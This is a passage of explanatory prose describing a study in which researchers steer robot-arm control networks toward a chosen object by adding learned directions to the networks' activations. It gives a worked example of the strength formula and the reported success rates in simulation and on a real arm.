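Robot experiments come closer to retargeting, because someone can name the object the robot should reach. In *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*, Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026) worked with networks that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Such a network may keep reaching for a familiar cup when the instruction asks for a plate, even though it can grasp plates.

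These networks start with random numbers and refine them step by step into a short sequence of movements. The researchers learned a set of directions that, when added to the activations during this refinement, each shift the movement in a consistent way. They then measured how far each one moves the gripper. To steer the arm, a person or a vision-language model points to an object, and a separate program compares its position with where the gripper would otherwise end up. In the simpler version of the method, the program picks the direction that best matches the correction d and sets its strength to

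α = (d · m) / (m · m)

where m is the direction's measured effect. If the gripper would end up 6 centimetres to the right of the plate, and a direction moves it 4 centimetres to the left at strength 1, the program uses a strength of 1.5.

On a difficult set of simulated tasks, this raised the success rate of one network, π0.5, from 5.3% to 20.6%. On a real robot arm, the score rose from 32% to 79%. In the simulated comparisons, the program received the objects' exact positions, so those results measure how well the steering works once the right object has been identified.

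The target is explicit here, but it is held outside the network, in the separate program, which also compares the gripper's position with it. The edits change only the network's representation of the movement and leave its visual and language inputs unchanged. In the more elaborate version, the program repeatedly predicts where the gripper will end up and adjusts the strengths of the edits to bring the gripper closer to the object. The network provides the skill of moving and grasping, and Gökmen and colleagues note that steering can only select movements the network could already produce.
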